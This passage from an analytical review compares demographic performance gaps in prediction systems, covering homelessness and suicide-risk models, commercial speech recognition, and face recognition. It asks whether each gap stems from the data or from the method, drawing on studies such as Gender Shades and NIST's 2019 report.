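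All three models did worse for veterans with no recorded race than for White veterans. The two groups had the same base rate, so their scores are directly comparable. The intervals overlap for XGBoost and OpenBioLLM and narrowly miss overlapping for BioClinical ModernBERT, so the difference could be due to chance. It could also be due to sparse records. Adding social factors such as housing and legal problems raised the standard methods' overall AUPRC by 15% to 30%, but the study does not show which groups benefited.

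The base rates also help explain why ModernBERT's nine-month AUPRC was much higher for veterans under 30 (8.9%) than for those aged 80 or over (1.8%). Homelessness affected 2.4% of the younger group and 0.2% of the older group. The AUPRC was less than four times the base rate for the younger group and more than eight times the base rate for the older group, so the older group's lower AUPRC is not evidence that older veterans were harder to predict.

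For all seven models, the researchers balanced the training data by pairing veterans who became homeless with others of the same sex, age band and race, so none of the models could learn from that data how much average risk differed by sex, age band or race. Because the models all shared this choice, comparing them can't show whether it affected predictions for particular groups.

### Suicide prediction by race and ethnicity

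*Study examines racial inequity in suicide prediction models* (Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute, 2021) describes research by Yates Coley and colleagues on almost 14 million mental health visits. They trained a logistic regression and a random forest on half of the patients to predict death by suicide within 90 days of a visit, and tested both models on the other half.

| Patients | Visits followed by suicide (all data) | Logistic regression AUC | Random forest AUC |
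|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2,134 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Race or ethnicity not recorded | 313 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 21 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

Both methods had large gaps between groups. The random forest's were somewhat smaller, partly because it did better for the two smaller groups and partly because it did worse for white patients. Logistic regression ranked 62% of white patients' visits that were followed by suicide in the top tenth of predicted risk, compared with 10% of Black patients'. For the random forest, the figures were 53% and 7%. But only 65 visits by Black patients in the whole dataset preceded a suicide, so the test half had about 30, and the 10% and 7% represent about three visits and two.

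Coley and colleagues suggest that Black, American Indian and Alaska Native patients have less access to mental health care, so their records contain less information about risk. Doctors may also diagnose their mental health conditions less often, and officials may record some of their suicides as accidents. The study did not test these explanations. Both methods used the same health and death records, so their similar results cannot distinguish the effects of missing information from those of wrongly recorded outcomes. Coley and colleagues add that training for the best overall performance favours white patients because they are the largest group. Both methods could share this weakness too.

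Later research suggests that health records can sometimes predict suicide risk well for American Indian patients. In *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population*, Haroz, Rebman and colleagues (2024) tested two existing models on nearly 332,000 visits to an Indian Health Service unit in the south-western United States. About 94% of the patients were American Indian or Alaska Native. For suicide attempts within 90 days, a model from the Mental Health Research Network had an AUC of 0.81 (95% interval 0.77 to 0.85), compared with 0.68 (0.64 to 0.72) for one from Vanderbilt University. The 10% of visits that the network's model ranked as riskiest included 51% of the visits followed by an attempt, compared with 20% for Vanderbilt's model.

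The Vanderbilt model's poor ranking of these patients was therefore avoidable. Haroz and colleagues suspect that its features caused the problem, because they rely heavily on counts of administrative and billing codes that vary with how a clinic records its work. The network's model used fewer features, chosen from known risk factors. But the two models also differed in algorithm and training population, so comparing them does not show whether the features were the cause. Both models needed recalibration before their predicted risks matched the observed frequencies.

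The AUC of 0.81 here is not directly comparable with the low AUC for American Indian patients in Coley's study, because it is for predicting suicide attempts and Coley's models predicted deaths. The network's model had an AUC of 0.86 for deaths, but there were only 37 deaths among all the patients.

Several other studies found smaller gaps or none. Kaiser Permanente audited the separate suicide-attempt model it used in Washington and found no racial or ethnic disparities. *Predicting suicide death after emergency department visits* used logistic regression and random forests on about 2.1 million visits, 899 of them followed by suicide, and found similar performance across racial and ethnic groups. In *Risk for Suicide Attempts Assessed Using the Patient Health Questionnaire–9*, a model for adolescents had an AUC of 0.79 for Black patients and 0.82 for white patients, a difference that was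 not statistically significant. The Black group included 200 adolescents who had attempted suicide, so its AUC estimate is much more reliable than one based on a few dozen cases.

How a model handles groups can also change the gap. *Subgroup-aware suicide risk prediction via functionally adaptive interaction regularized regression* compared separate logistic regressions for each group with a single model that gives groups their own coefficients. For groups defined by two attributes, such as age and psychological distress, the single model reduced the gap in precision among the 5% of people ranked most at risk by 49% to 86%. Both methods used the same survey data, so at least part of the gap came from fitting separate models.

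#### A gap that may come from the test

Even a gap that appears with every method may come from how researchers divided the data. Josselyn, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction*, trained eight models and a combination of them on visits to a Massachusetts health system. Every method appeared to predict risk much better for mental health clinics (AUC 0.95 to 0.98) than for primary care (0.62 to 0.80). But when they trained each model in one setting and tested it in the other, XGBoost had an AUC of 0.79 for primary care and 0.81 for mental health clinics.

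The researchers split the data by visit rather than by patient, so the same patient could appear in both the training and test data, as could different visits before the same suicide attempt. People in mental health care tend to return often, which could have inflated the scores for those clinics. Real differences between the settings could also explain why the gap shrank. Splitting the data by patient would separate the two explanations.

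The study also found lower sensitivity for Black patients, but the primary-care test data included only one Black patient with a suicide attempt.

### Speech recognition

Speech recognition offers clearer evidence about causes, because a human transcript shows what the speaker said. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Black and white Americans. It used 2,141 recordings from each group, with the groups matched by age and sex. Herlihy and colleagues later reanalysed the same recordings.

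The word error rate is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words in the human transcript. It averaged 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers, and all five systems had a gap. Microsoft's system was the most accurate, with rates of 0.27 and 0.15. Apple's was the least accurate, with rates of 0.45 and 0.23, so Microsoft's error rate for Black speakers was higher than Apple's for white speakers.

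Switching from Apple's system to Microsoft's would have reduced the gap in error rates between Black and white speakers from 0.22 to 0.12, but the rate for Black speakers would still have been almost twice the rate for white speakers. The choice of system therefore affected Black speakers' error rate much more than it affected the ratio between the two groups' rates.

Speech recognition systems of that time typically combined an acoustic model, which links sounds to possible words, with a language model, which estimates which words are likely to occur together. To separate the effects of the two, Koenecke and colleagues compared short phrases that Black and white speakers had said word for word the same. The gap was about as large on these phrases as before, which suggests that differences in grammar or vocabulary did not cause it.

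The researchers also tested publicly available language models on the transcripts. Overall, the Black speakers' words were no harder for these models to predict, although the models did worse on some features of African American English, such as leaving out "is" or "are". Both tests suggest that the disparity comes from the acoustic models. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers could not examine the companies' own models.

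Koenecke and colleagues suggest that the companies trained their systems on too few recordings of Black speakers. This is plausible because people could transcribe the recordings, so the sound contained enough information to recover most of the words. The gap was therefore largely learning error, even though all five systems had it. The researchers did not test their explanation directly by retraining the systems with more speech from Black speakers. The tests date from 2019, so the error rates do not describe current systems.

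### Face recognition

The Gender Shades study, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru (2018), tested three commercial gender classifiers on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The error rates were:

| Program | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
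| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Although all three did worst on darker-skinned women, Face++ was almost perfect on darker-skinned men, while IBM misclassified 12% of them.

In *Actionable Auditing*, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini (2019) tested newer versions of the programs on the same photographs. The error rate for darker-skinned women fell to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Face++ and 17.0% for IBM. Since the photographs were the same, most of the original errors by Microsoft and Face++ were avoidable. The companies knew about the first study and may have tuned their programs to similar photographs, so the improvement could be smaller on other faces. Amazon's program, which the first study had not tested, misclassified 31.4% of the darker-skinned women.

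Face recognition software decides whether two photographs show the same person. A false positive is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of one person. For a 2019 report on demographic effects, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs of 8 million people. With so many photographs, small samples could not explain the main gaps in error rates between demographic groups.

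False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. When the software compared two photographs at a time, false positives were most common among people from East and West Africa and East Asia and least common among people from Eastern Europe. But several algorithms from Chinese developers had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, so these faces were not inherently hard to tell apart. The difference most likely arose because the developers trained their algorithms on different faces. NIST did not have the training data and did not test this explanation.

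Some of the most accurate algorithms for searching a large database had no detectable difference in false positives between the groups NIST tested, so the large gaps in other algorithms were avoidable for that task with 2019 technology. A buyer needs the results for the particular algorithm and task, because an average over all developers would hide these differences.

The photographs contributed to false negatives. In lower-quality pictures taken at border crossings, these errors were more common among people born in Africa and the Caribbean. Better cameras and lighting at the crossings could reduce these errors, whichever algorithm is in use. NIST has continued to test new algorithms since 2019, so its older error rates should not be used to judge current products.

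### Comparing the causes

The cases differ in how well the evidence separates the data from the method:

| Case | Does the gap depend on the method? | Most likely cause | Useful next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children in Liberia | little | missing features | add malaria and blood tests |
| Children in Ghana and Bolivia, with models trained elsewhere | strongly | the method | check which features fail to transfer |
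| Veterans with no recorded race | little | undecided | compare people with equally full records |
| American Indian patients and suicide risk | strongly, between existing models | undecided | train several methods on the same features |
| Black speakers | in size, but all five systems had a gap | too few training recordings | retrain with more speech from Black speakers |
| False positives in face recognition | strongly | developers' training data or methods | retrain one algorithm on different sets of faces |

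Gaps between groups persist across methods in both the Liberian anaemia predictions and the speech recognition tests. People could transcribe the speech recordings, so a better system could have made fewer errors, but nobody has shown that the Liberian survey answers contain enough information to identify anaemic children more accurately. Independent evidence that a person or another system can do the task can rule out irreducible error as the main cause of a gap, whereas agreement between methods cannot.

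Systems from separate companies can make the same errors, because the companies may train on the same public recordings or photographs, or collect their own from similar users. They rarely publish details of this data. Researchers could test whether one group's speech is harder to recognise by training one system on equal amounts of speech from each group and then varying the amounts.

More training data would not be enough to close the gap between racial groups in suicide prediction if the recorded causes of death are wrong. Investigators could review a random sample of deaths recorded as accidents in each group to find out how much of the gap these errors explain. If they explain little, missing diagnoses and limited access to care become more likely causes.
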